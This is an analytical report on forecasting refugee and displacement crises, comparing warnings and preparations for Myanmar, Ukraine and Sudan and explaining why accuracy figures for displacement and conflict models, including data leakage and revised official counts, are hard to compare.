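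The Early Warning Project later moved the start of the mass killing of the Rohingya to 2016. Its *State of the World* (2018) recorded that the killing passed the threshold in 2017, but the project dates a campaign from the first year in which more than 100 civilians died. The crowd's squared error was 0.0001, nearly perfect, when scored against the answer given at the time, but 0.98, nearly as bad as possible, when scored against the project's later data.

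#### What UNHCR knew and what it had ready

UNHCR's own warning system, the High Alert List for Emergency Preparedness, rates each country operation as at low, medium or high risk of an emergency. About three weeks before the exodus, UNHCR rated Bangladesh as medium. The reasons it gave were that Bangladesh's government labelled the Rohingya "undocumented Myanmar nationals" instead of refugees, and that the office's staff were already stretched. These reasons had little to do with events in Myanmar.

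UNHCR's staff had better information than the rating reflected. The agency had an office in Maungdaw, inside Rakhine. The Rohingya had already fled in large numbers in 1978, 1991 and October 2016, when about 74,000 crossed the border. After the 2016 expulsions, John McKissick, who ran UNHCR's office in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, told the BBC that the Myanmar government's ultimate goal was ethnic cleansing. Sida and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted the exact timing or scale, but that the risk of further expulsions was clearly high.

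The preparations did not match that risk. UNHCR had little emergency stock and a small team looking after 34,000 registered refugees, so it responded from what the evaluation calls a "standing start". Kjærum and Madsen quote a similar finding about UNICEF, the UN children's agency, whose two-year strategy of March 2017 contained no contingency plan for a new influx.

A higher rating might not have changed much, because Bangladesh did not allow UNHCR to work outside the two registered camps. IOM led the aid for everyone else. UNHCR might not have been allowed to hand out any tents it bought, and Sida and colleagues call its reluctance to buy them logical. The government lifted the restriction on 14 September, when more than 370,000 people had already arrived, and UNHCR began emergency distributions on 19 September. Until then, the Bangladeshi army, local people, charities and agencies that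 already had supplies nearby provided much of the aid.

The same agency made good use of a forecast a few months later. In early 2018 it commissioned a map of flood and landslide risks in the new camps, which showed about 150,000 people at risk. With IOM and others it moved 24,400 people from the most dangerous places by early August, and it distributed nearly 80,000 kits for tying down shelters. By mid-August one person had died as a direct result of the weather. The monsoon was not especially severe that year, so the preparations only partly explain the low death toll. This forecast was also easier to act on, because the agency knew roughly when the rain would come and no government objected.

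### Ukraine: a precise warning that no indicator model gave

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. A million refugees had left within a week, two million by 8 March and four million by 30 March. By May the number was nearly 6 million, according to *Using Internet Measurements to Map the 2022 Ukrainian Refugee Crisis* (Mizrahi, 2022).

Foresight's forecast of displaced Ukrainians for the end of 2022 was about a fifteenth of the official count. According to the notes to the Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023), its forecasts for both 2022 and 2023 did not take the war into account. This was unavoidable for 2022, because the model's data ended before the invasion, but it is harder to excuse for 2023, because the war was already ten months old when that year began. Anyone using the 2023 forecast would have had to replace it by hand.

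Ukraine's record would have misled most models of this type. Russian-backed forces had been fighting the government in the east since 2014, and about 1.4 million people were still displaced inside the country in 2019. But the fighting had settled into a low-level stalemate, so past trends suggested slow change. The invasion depended on a decision in Moscow, which no model could have predicted from Ukraine's infant mortality, income or type of government. Conflict Forecast does not try to forecast invasions.

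#### The intelligence warnings

The best warning of the invasion of Ukraine came from the American and British governments. In early December 2021 US officials said that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. In January Britain publicly accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. On 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. US officials had estimated, weeks before people began to flee, that a full invasion could produce between one and five million refugees. The number passed five million in April, but the estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

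These governments could see the troops and had information about Russian plans, which public data sets do not contain. They predicted this invasion much better than any model did, but one success is not enough to show how reliable intelligence is. French intelligence doubted that Russia would invade, because Russia would lose so much by it, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic. A planner in a neighbouring country therefore had to choose between confident governments that disagreed, and none of them had published a long record of past forecasts that would have helped the planner choose.

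#### What was prepared

Some governments did act. Poland said before the invasion that it was preparing for as many as a million refugees. A million people had crossed its border by 6 March, ten days into the war, so the plan was far too small, but it was much better than having none. On 4 March the EU activated for the first time a 2001 directive that gave Ukrainians the right to live and work in its member states without individual asylum claims. The quick activation spared asylum offices the kind of backlog that had overwhelmed Germany in 2015, and it required only an existing law, not a forecast.

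### Sudan: a known war and an unexpected battlefield

Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The commanders of the two forces had shared power since their coup in 2021. Within five weeks more than a million people had fled their homes, about a quarter of them to other countries. By the end of the year about 6 million had fled within Sudan and about 1.5 million had gone abroad.

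Foresight had forecast less than half the number of displaced Sudanese that UNHCR counted at the end of 2023, although Sudan was already known to be fragile. The Early Warning Project had put it at the top of its list in 2017, and the Fragile States Index had it among the ten most fragile countries in 2022.

Sudan also shows that a high risk score can be of little use to a planner. VIEWS and Conflict Forecast are trained partly on past violence, and fighting in Darfur and Blue Nile killed hundreds of people in 2022. Such violence raises a country's risk score but directs attention to the places where it happened. Khartoum had largely escaped Sudan's long civil wars, so a warning for the country as a whole would not have led an aid agency to move its warehouses out of the capital.

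The usual definitions of conflict also obscure sudden escalation. Conflict Forecast counts a country as in conflict if organised violence kills even one person there in a month, so the start of Sudan's worst war in decades would be an onset only if nobody had died in such violence the month before. A model could correctly predict conflict deaths in Sudan for April 2023 without indicating that there would be major fighting in the capital.

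#### What people outside the models expected

Political reporting contained better clues, but few people drew the right conclusion from them. In December 2022 Sudan's generals and civilian parties signed a deal to return to civilian rule and merge the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) into the army. The army wanted the merger done in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. On 13 April 2023, two days before the fighting started, the army publicly warned that the RSF was moving troops without its approval.

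The International Crisis Group left Sudan off its list of ten conflicts to watch in 2023. The US and Britain, which had been well informed about Ukraine, had embassy staff in Khartoum when the fighting began and had to fly them out a week later. Unlike a large invasion, which requires months of visible preparation, a war between two forces that already share a city can start in a morning, possibly without either commander having set a date.

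Aid agencies had large operations in Sudan, which already hosted about a million refugees from other countries, but had designed those operations for a different emergency. Many had their headquarters and stores in Khartoum. The World Food Programme suspended its work for about two weeks after three of its staff died in Darfur on the first day of the fighting. In May the UN revised its aid plan for the year, raising the number of people it aimed to help from 12.5 million to 18 million.

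### Simulating where people will go

Once a war has started, the most useful forecast for an aid agency may be how the refugees will divide among the camps. Flee, the program that EUMigraTool used for Europe, forecasts this by moving thousands of simulated people, called agents, across a map. Its developers built it for African wars.

The map is a network of places joined by routes, each with a length. The one for South Sudan's war has 58 places (conflict zones, towns and camps) and 69 routes. Each simulated day, the program adds new agents in the conflict zones and determines at random whether each existing agent moves. In the original settings, an agent always leaves a conflict zone, but has a 30 per cent chance of leaving an ordinary town and a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving a camp.

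An agent that moves is more likely to choose a near place than a far one, and a camp than a town. The program gives each neighbouring place a weight (2 for a camp, 1 for a town and 0.25 for a conflict zone) and divides the weight by the distance. If an agent can go to a camp 100 kilometres away, a town 50 kilometres away or a conflict zone 50 kilometres away, the results are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.005, so the chances are 44, 44 and 11 per cent. Users can also close a border or open a camp partway through a run to see how the flow would change.

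Suleimenova, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced agent-based modelling approach for forced displacement predictions*, propose feeding satellite images, news and social media into the Flee program and discuss Ukraine as a possible use, but have not tested this. Ukraine would be a difficult case because Flee is designed for people who travel to camps, while most refugees from Ukraine travelled by train or car and settled in ordinary housing, often in countries that do not border Ukraine.

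#### The error against camp registrations

The developers compare the simulated number of people in each camp with UNHCR's registrations:

error = Σ |simulated − registered| / total registered

The sum runs over all the camps. If 60,000 refugees are really in camp A and 40,000 in camp B, and the simulation puts 70,000 in A and 30,000 in B, the differences add up to 20,000. Dividing by the 100,000 refugees gives an error of 0.2, although the simulation has put 10,000 people, or 10 per cent, in the wrong camp. When the totals match, the error is twice the share of misplaced people, because each of them counts once as missing from one camp and once as extra in another.

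Suleimenova, Bell and Groen (2017), in *A generalized simulation development approach for predicting refugee destinations*, tested the Flee simulation on three African conflicts. It placed more than 75 per cent of refugees correctly after the first 12 days and consistently beat simpler forecasts. This is a good result for such simple rules, but errors are largest in the first 12 days, when agencies most need help. In the first 12 days of their respective crises, 123,000 Rohingya reached Bangladesh and two million people left Ukraine. The simulation also received the total number of refugees as an input, so it forecast only their distribution.

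#### Replacing recorded conflict with predicted conflict

Flee also needs the locations of fighting as input. Tests on past wars can take these from ACLED's records, but forecasts require assumptions about future fighting. When Save the Children used Flee during the war in Tigray, it relied on its experts to describe how the conflict might develop.

In *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events* (2025), Xue, Schincariol and colleagues replaced the experts with a random forest. The model uses each place's geography, economy and population, whether there was fighting there on each of the last 31 days, and how much fighting there was elsewhere in the past week and month. More than 95 per cent of the observations are peaceful, so a model trained on all of them would forecast peace nearly everywhere. They therefore kept only one in 20 of the peaceful ones for training.

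They tried a daily version, which predicts whether there will be fighting in each place on each day, and an onset version, which predicts the day fighting will first reach each place and assumes it continues until the simulation ends. The table shows Flee's average error with recorded conflict and with each type of prediction, using the more realistic of two sets of movement rules.

| War and length of simulation | Recorded conflict | Predicted, daily | Predicted, onset |
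|---|---|---|---|
| Mali 2012, 300 days | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Burundi 2015, 396 days | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| South Sudan 2013, 604 days | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Central African Republic 2013, 820 days | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Replacing actual fighting with predicted fighting made the simulation less accurate only for the Central African Republic, where the share of misplaced people rose from about 14 per cent to 21 per cent with the daily version and 17 per cent with the onset version. Xue and colleagues think this may be because that simulation was long and conflict forecasts get worse with time. In the other three wars, using predictions made the simulation more accurate. Across both sets of rules, the error fell in 12 of 16 comparisons.

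The conflict forecasts were not good. In South Sudan, the daily version caught only about 5 per cent of the observations with fighting, and its AUROC was close to what random guessing would give. In Burundi, where it did best, with an AUROC of 0.78, roughly six out of seven predictions of fighting were false alarms. Yet Flee's error fell in both countries, and Xue and colleagues found no clear link between the accuracy of the conflict forecast and that of the simulation. They suggest that ACLED may have missed important events, that their method of converting its records into inputs may be too crude, or that UNHCR's registrations may be incomplete.

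Another possibility is that the distribution of refugees depends mostly on where the camps are and which roads lead to them, so errors in predicting battles do little harm to the forecast. Running Flee with randomly placed battles would help test this. If it did about as well, the random forest would be adding little.

The test was also easier than real forecasting, because each run begins at the outbreak of a known war and uses camp locations that the researchers could look up afterwards. An agency running Flee in the first week would have to guess where camps would open. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that neither version can yet estimate how many people a future conflict will displace.

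Mehrab and colleagues (2024), in *An agent-based framework to study forced migration*, built a synthetic population of 46 million Ukrainians and simulated how many would leave each day in response to conflict events in the first phase of the war. Users can enter different conflict scenarios and get a flow for each. The model does not forecast where the refugees will go, as Xue and colleagues point out, so an agency would also need a model like Flee.

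### Tracking the exodus from Ukraine online

Ukrainians left an unusually good record of their flight, because most had smartphones and neighbouring countries counted border crossings daily. Singh, Donato and colleagues used this record in *Forced Migration from Ukraine*, a Georgetown University presentation, to examine which public data would have helped predict the flow to Poland, Slovakia and Hungary over the first six months. They compared Twitter posts, Google searches, newspaper articles, and event data from ACLED and GDELT. From the text sources they built indicators on subjects such as leaving, physical danger, food, health and politics, using Ukrainian keywords like "taking train to" and "explosion".

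Their model relates each day's outflow y to one or more of these indicators:

E[log y(t)] = β × z(t) + δ(day of the week)

The equation uses a logarithm because the outflow changed by orders of magnitude. The term z(t) is the average of an indicator over a window of days, which the researchers can shift earlier or later. If average searches from 13 to 7 days ago fit today's outflow best, a planner has a week's notice. If searches made after people have left fit best, the indicator can only describe what has happened.

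The team divided the exodus into two phases. During the first surge, the best indicators were the negative tone of news in GDELT and newspaper coverage of health. Afterwards, they were searches about food shortages and the simplest indicator, the previous week's average outflow. The researchers conclude that this average is a reasonable forecast once the initial surge has passed and that, of the other signals, Google searches generally best described the flow as it happened. *The Digital Trail of Ukraine's 2022 Refugee Exodus* (Wycoff, 2023) describes related work by the same group comparing Twitter and Google indicators for three neighbouring countries.

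These results are weaker evidence of forecasting ability than they look. The outflow rose sharply after the invasion and then fell, as did almost everything Ukrainians posted or searched for about the war. Two series that rise and fall together will fit each other well even if neither helps predict changes in the other. The team also tried about 20 indicators at lags of up to 20 days in either direction. With hundreds of combinations and only one exodus, some would fit well by luck. To find out whether searches about food predict flight, researchers would have to apply the same indicator to another war without readjusting it.

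Other researchers used online data to estimate where Ukrainians had already gone. *The potential of Facebook advertising data for understanding flows of people* (2022) used the number of Ukrainian-speaking users that Facebook reports to advertisers. By the fifth week of the war, Poland accounted for 33 per cent of the EU's increase in these users, Germany for 17 per cent and Czechia for 15 per cent. Before the war, the user numbers had a correlation of 0.93 with official statistics on Ukrainians living abroad, which is a good reason to trust them. Mizrahi estimated the number of Ukrainians in each country from visits to Ukrainian websites.

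Such estimates are not forecasts, but they are available sooner than official statistics on where people have settled, which can take months. IOM also produced nationwide figures on displacement inside Ukraine less than three weeks after the invasion, and it asked people about their plans to move or return. All these methods depend on people having a working phone, so they are less suitable for Darfur or Rakhine than for Kyiv.

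### Onset, scale and direction

The three crises differed most in how much warning there was of when they would start. Indicator models had rated Myanmar and Sudan as dangerous for years, but their scores did not predict when a crisis would begin. Only the warnings about Ukraine came close to the date, and they came from spying on one government, Russia's. If this pattern holds, better indicators will mainly improve the list of dangerous countries, which was already the strongest part of the warnings.

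For the scale, aid agencies had to rely on estimates that UN staff made after people had begun to flee.

| Crisis | When the UN made the estimate | Refugees expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 6 September 2017 | Up to 300,000 | 370,000 by 12 September |
| Ukraine | 1 March 2022 | Up to 4 million in the coming months | 4 million by 30 March |
| Ukraine | April 2022 | 8.3 million by the end of the year | 5.7 million |
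| Sudan | May 2023 | 860,000 by October | About 1.2 million |
| Sudan | August 2023 | 1.8 million by the end of the year | About 1.5 million |

The first estimate was too low in all three crises, and the second was too high in the two that had one. UNHCR's planners made the same two mistakes in Syria, first underestimating the acceleration and then expecting it to last. For Ukraine, the size of the second error depends on which UNHCR count is used. The running total at the end of 2022 was about 7.9 million, close to the plan, but the annual statistics later gave 5.7 million.

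An error in the total number of people fleeing carries over into any forecast of where they will go. Even if Flee had divided the 860,000 people in the first Sudan plan between countries in the right proportions, its error would have been 0.28, about the same as its best result using recorded conflict.

The direction of flight was easiest to forecast in Myanmar, where almost everyone crossed the same short border. Ukrainians mostly went to Poland and other countries with large Ukrainian communities, as a forecaster would have expected. Fernandes's *Machine Learning Prediction of Conflict-Driven Refugee Migration* similarly concludes that past migration and economic conditions predict flows from Syria, Afghanistan and Ukraine better than the intensity of the conflict does. But her best model had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, so its ranking of these predictors is weak evidence.

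In Sudan, even the predicted direction of flight was partly wrong. UNHCR's plan of May 2023 expected Egypt and South Sudan to receive the most people, which made sense while the fighting was centred on Khartoum. The RSF and allied militias then attacked the Masalit, an ethnic group in West Darfur, and hundreds of thousands of people fled over the nearest border, into Chad. By the end of the year Chad had taken in more new Sudanese refugees than any other country.

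## Why the accuracy figures are hard to compare

The Danish Refugee Council reports an average error of 19 per cent for Foresight, and the EU asylum agency's scientists reported 7 per cent for a model of Syrian asylum applications in Germany. These figures are hard to compare because Foresight forecasts everyone displaced from a country a year or more ahead, while the asylum model forecasts applications on a single route up to four weeks ahead. Scores can also look good because the test years suited the model, or because the map includes thousands of cells that nobody flees. Several problems would remain even if every team used the same places, years and score.

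### Small errors on large totals

Suppose a country has 10.0 million displaced people at the end of one year and 10.5 million at the end of the next. A forecast of 10.1 million for the second year is less than 4 per cent too low, but it misses four-fifths of the 500,000 increase. An agency that relied on it would have no shelter ready for 400,000 people.

As in the later Syrian refugee plans, the percentage is small because most of the people had already fled. The table compares four possible forecasts. The last column divides each forecast's error by the error of a forecast of no change, so a value below 1 means the forecast had the smaller error.

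| Forecast | Error as a share of the total | Forecast rise (actual: 0.5 million) | Error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 million | 4.8% | none | 1.0 |
| 10.1 million | 3.8% | 0.1 million | 0.8 |
| 10.4 million | 1.0% | 0.4 million | 0.2 |
| 11.0 million | 4.8% | 1.0 million | 1.0 |

All four forecasts are within 5 per cent of the total, including one of no rise and one of twice the actual rise.

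The same miss of 400,000 would be an error of 27 per cent in a country where the number of displaced people rose from 1.0 to 1.5 million. A model's average percentage error therefore depends on how many old, large crises are in the test. A 2020 review of Foresight by the Centre for Humanitarian Data found that the model scored well on long crises such as Afghanistan's but did not capture sudden ones.

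R² has the same weakness when modellers apply it to totals. Suppose countries' displaced populations typically differ from the cross-country average by 3 million and change by 0.3 million in a year. Copying last year's figures would give an R² of about 1 − 0.3²/3² = 0.99, even though this method never forecasts a change.

Percentage errors on the change itself are not much better, because they become huge when the change is small. If the number rises by 1,000 and the forecast was a rise of 50,000, the error is 4,900 per cent. It is safer to add up the errors over many countries and divide by the total error of a no-change forecast, much as EconAI does for flows.

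### Later information in the test

Researchers use the term leakage for information from after the forecast date getting into a hindcast. This can go unnoticed. Statistical offices, for example, revise economic figures for years, so a hindcast for 2012 that uses today's estimate of 2011 income relies on a number that nobody had in 2012.

Testing on shuffled data can also inflate accuracy. Many researchers divide their data at random into five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating until they have tested it on every part. With yearly data on countries, the model may then train on a country's data for 2011 and 2013 and be tested on 2012. If the country was at war in both 2011 and 2013, the model can predict war in 2012 without having learned what causes wars.

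Filling in missing values can leak information too. Software usually estimates a missing value from similar cases. If researchers run it on the training and test years together, and include the column that records wars, it may fill in a war year's missing income with a figure typical of war years. The model then appears to predict the war, but it is using an income figure estimated partly from the record of that war.

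Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, looked for leakage in research on forecasting civil war. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that made such forecasts, whose forecasts had been tested on separate data, and whose complete code and data were available. They found leakage in four, by Muchlinski and colleagues, Colaresi and Mahmood, Wang, and Kaufman and colleagues. These were the only four of the 12 that claimed complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

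| Study | What leaked | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | They filled gaps in training and test data together, and 95% of the test data was missing | Random forest no better than logistic regression |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | They reused a data set with the same fault | Random forest no better than logistic regression |
| Wang | Wang reused the data set and also shuffled the years | Lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01 |
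| Kaufman and colleagues | They used other records of civil war as inputs and shuffled the years | No model beat repeating the previous year's outcome |

Kaufman and colleagues had reported near-perfect accuracy, which is less surprising when some of the inputs are other researchers' lists of civil wars.

These corrections show that a published advantage can come entirely from a mistake, but not that machine learning is useless for forecasting conflict. More detailed data, such as monthly news text, may give complex models more to work with, and Conflict Forecast avoids the shuffling problem by retraining every month on earlier data only. According to the website of Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* project, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Outsiders need the code and data, which many forecasting teams in aid agencies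 and governments do not publish. Other fields have similar problems, and by May 2024 the website listed errors in 648 papers from 30 fields.

Kapoor and Narayanan also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis, reported an AUROC of 0.85 for its model, but the test data contained only 11 onsets of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true score could plausibly be anywhere between 0.66 and 0.95, and that the model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with. A model that scored 0.75 on a different set of 11 onsets could be just as good.

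Test data become a less reliable check on a model the more often they are used, even if the model never trained on them. Ward, Metternich and colleagues, in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, warn of "second-order over-fitting", which happens when a team tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the test data. The risk is greatest when there are few cases and many variables, as in most work on new wars and mass flight. Live forecasts avoid this problem because the events they are tested on have not happened yet.

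### Official counts that change

Checking even a live forecast requires a reliable count to compare it with. The Centre for Humanitarian Data judged that the limited quality of displacement data was the main constraint on Foresight's reliability.

Uganda shows how large the problem can be. In June 2018 it reported 1,470,981 refugees and asylum seekers. At the end of October the number was 1,154,352, according to *Implications of the refugee biometric registration for response planning and financing*, a publication by the Ugandan research centre EPRC. The number fell mostly because many people on the old lists did not turn up when the government and UNHCR checked identities across the country with biometric equipment, rather than because refugees went home that summer.

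ISS Africa's *How Uganda and UNHCR failed refugees* reports that the check of refugee numbers cost $11 million and followed allegations that refugee operations were inflating the numbers and skimming aid. UNHCR denied any fraud. Both UNHCR and the government said that such checks often lower the count, and that the rush of South Sudanese refugees in 2016 and 2017 had overwhelmed registration. Fraud and overwhelmed registration could each be part of the explanation.

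A forecast of no change made in June would have been 27 per cent too high in October, even if no refugees had moved. A model that forecast the departure of 300,000 people would have scored almost perfectly despite being wrong about what happened. The false fall in the recorded number also stays in the data, which may be used to train later models.

Counts can jump upwards for similar reasons. UNHCR's figures for the end of 2022 showed a sharp rise in Afghan refugees because of revised estimates of the number in Iran. In the first half of 2023 the number rose again, from 5.7 to 6.1 million, mostly because of new estimates from Pakistan's government, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That was about a third of the worldwide increase in refugees in those six months. A modeller who looked for the cause in Afghanistan's economy or security would mostly have been trying to explain changes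 in the estimates.

A host country that receives aid based on its number of refugees gains from a high count, while a government whose own people are fleeing may want a low one. Petrova points out that some authoritarian governments withhold data on displacement. Any team that publishes an accuracy score should say which count it used and when it downloaded the data, because a forecast that looks good against the first published figure can look poor against the revised one.

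### Conflict datasets that disagree

Conflict deaths are a main input to displacement models and the outcome that VIEWS and Conflict Forecast try to predict, but datasets differ on what they count. In 2021, Mexico was the most dangerous country in the world for civilians by ACLED's data, while UCDP recorded almost no civilian deaths there. A model that rated Mexico's civilians as safe would therefore have been right by UCDP's figures and badly wrong by ACLED's. Yet UCDP recorded more deaths in organised violence overall in Mexico that year, nearly 19,000 compared with about 8,300 in ACLED.

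Machine-coded datasets, in which software records events from news articles without human checks, can put events in the wrong place. When an article does not say where in a country something happened, one such dataset, GDELT, places the event at the country's centre, which in Nigeria falls in the Federal Capital Territory. In 2014 the statistics website FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to study kidnappings in Nigeria, found unusually many for the population in that territory, and then had to apologise for its conclusions. The EU asylum agency's model uses GDELT only for whole countries, so this error would do it little harm, but a model of districts or grid cells would have shown a crisis in the wrong place.

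Murphy and colleagues describe two errors by automated systems. One classified a news story about a hippo attack at Victoria Falls as a clash between Zimbabwe and the US. The other rated 25 events between the US and Iran in June 2019 as about as severe as a nuclear war, although most were exchanges of words.

People who code events by hand also disagree on method. ACLED's researchers have argued that narrow definitions and a reliance on international media hide much of the world's violence. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, defended UCDP, which he directs, against this criticism. A narrow definition that stays the same for decades suits some purposes and a broad one suits others, so forecasters do not need to decide who is right. But scores against different datasets are not comparable, even when the forecasting teams all call the outcome "conflict".

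### Warnings that prevent the crisis

A good warning may also be counted as a false alarm if agencies act on it and prevent the crisis. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 20 districts a 50 per cent chance of a crisis, so about ten should have one without aid. If agencies send aid to all 20 and prevent four crises, only six happen, and precision falls from 50 to 30 per cent. Anyone who did not know about the aid would conclude that the model was overconfident.

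Retraining the model can do further damage. Where agencies have prevented a crisis, the new data show the usual danger signs but no crisis, so the retrained model gives similar districts a lower risk. If agencies stay away as a result, the crises return.

The simplest way to tell whether aid prevented a predicted crisis or the forecast was wrong is to compare districts where agencies acted with equally risky ones where they did not. But agencies usually go where they expect the worst, so the districts they helped may have more crises than the others even if the help worked. An agency with money for 10 of 20 equally risky districts could avoid this problem by choosing the 10 at random. Another option is to compare districts just above the trigger for aid with those just below it, since their risks are almost the same.

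Both methods need far more cases than any agency has. Researchers would need about 93 districts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between crisis rates of 50 and 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At 20 warnings a year, that would take more than nine years. Many aid workers would also object to leaving people without help for the sake of a test, although an agency that cannot afford to help everyone has to leave some out anyway. Diplomats who talk a government or a militia out of an attack rarely publish an account of it, so researchers often have no list of the places where somebody acted.

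Without lotteries, researchers have to rely on statistical adjustment. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) did this for IMF programmes, which support a country's economic policies. The programmes tend to go to countries with a high risk of conflict, so simply comparing countries with and without them would make the programmes look harmful. After adjusting for this, Mueller and colleagues estimate that the programmes reduced the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points on average. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would give, because the adjustment may miss some of the reasons countries get a programme, and the IMF has an interest in the result.

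Even if the estimate is right, an effect of this size would not explain most false alarms. In the hindcasts behind Conflict Forecast, violence followed 16 per cent of the warnings at the lowest-cost cut-off. If prevention had lowered the risk by 4 percentage points in every country warned about, 20 per cent of the warnings would have come true without it, and 80 per cent would still have been false. A team that attributes its false alarms to prevention should be able to say who acted, where and when.

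A model's accuracy is easiest to judge before anyone acts on its forecasts. *CERES* (2026), a system that forecasts severe food shortages, is not linked to any funding trigger and publishes a running record of how its forecasts turned out. Some agencies may still respond to its alerts, but a few years of results would provide a baseline for judging later forecasts that do release aid.

### What a wrong warning costs

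Users also disagree about which errors matter. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed crisis and q the chance of a crisis. A warning then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of q × M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

q > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a missed crisis is as bad as a false alarm, 25 per cent if it is three times as bad, and 20 per cent if it is four times as bad. Mueller and Rauh's cut-off for preventing wars follows the same rule, where F is the price of the intervention and M is the net saving lost by not intervening.

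Suppose an aid agency would waste 200,000 dollars by moving supplies to a district that stays quiet, and would lose 3.8 million dollars if a crisis caught it unprepared. Its threshold for acting is 0.2 / (0.2 + 3.8), or 5 per cent. If a model gives the district a 12 per cent chance of crisis, the expected cost is 176,000 dollars for acting and 456,000 for waiting, so the agency should act. A government deciding whether to evacuate its embassy might put the cost of a false alarm at 6 million dollars and that of a miss at 9 million. Its threshold is 40 per cent, so it should wait, given the same forecast.

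The best version of a model therefore depends on who uses it. Ward and colleagues fitted a well-known statistical model of civil war, by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, to data up to 1999 and used it to forecast 2000 to 2009, when 33 civil wars began. The table shows their results at four cut-offs. The last two columns add up the errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed war as 5 for one user and 100 for another.

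| Cut-off | Wars caught | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 155 | 3,100 |
| 30% | 3 | 26 | 176 | 3,026 |
| 10% | 15 | 256 | 346 | 2,056 |
| 5% | 21 | 508 | 568 | 1,708 |

The strictest cut-off is best for the first user, although it misses 31 of the 33 wars. For the second user it is the worst of the four, and the loosest is best. The strictest cut-off scores highest on accuracy, because accuracy counts a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad. It also scores highest on F1, so the second user would choose badly by following either score.

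The formula also assumes that the probabilities are right, but these were far too high, implying about 81 new wars in the decade. Lowering the cut-off from 30 to 10 per cent caught 12 more wars and added 230 false alarms, so war broke out in only about 5 per cent of the cases that the model rated between 10 and 30 per cent. The formula gives the first user a threshold of 17 per cent, but with these probabilities that threshold would have produced many warnings that were not worth acting on. An agency should check a model's calibration before it applies the formula.

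Dividing crises into size bands can also distort warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), a paper from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, describes a warning system that treats moderate, severe and extreme events separately and ignores any chance below 10 per cent. A forecast that gives each category a 9 per cent chance produces no warning, although the chance of at least a moderate event is 27 per cent. A forecast with an 11 per cent chance of a moderate event and no chance of anything worse does produce a warning. The paper avoids this by using the chance of "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse" instead. Displacement forecasts that sort outflows into bands could do the same.

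Publishing probabilities lets each user choose a threshold, which is better than having the modellers choose one for everybody. *CERES* reports probabilities for this reason, but it also sorts regions into alert tiers. These tiers depend on weights chosen by judgement, and changing the weights by 20 per cent moves 4 of the 43 regions into a different tier. The Centre for Humanitarian Data asked the Danish Refugee Council to weight Foresight's errors by how much risk its users are willing to take, and to give those users guidance on handling wrong forecasts.

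The answer also depends on who estimates the losses. Donors pay for a false alarm, but most of the harm from a missed crisis falls on the families who arrive somewhere with no shelter or clean water. An agency that counts only its own spending will underestimate M and set its threshold too high.
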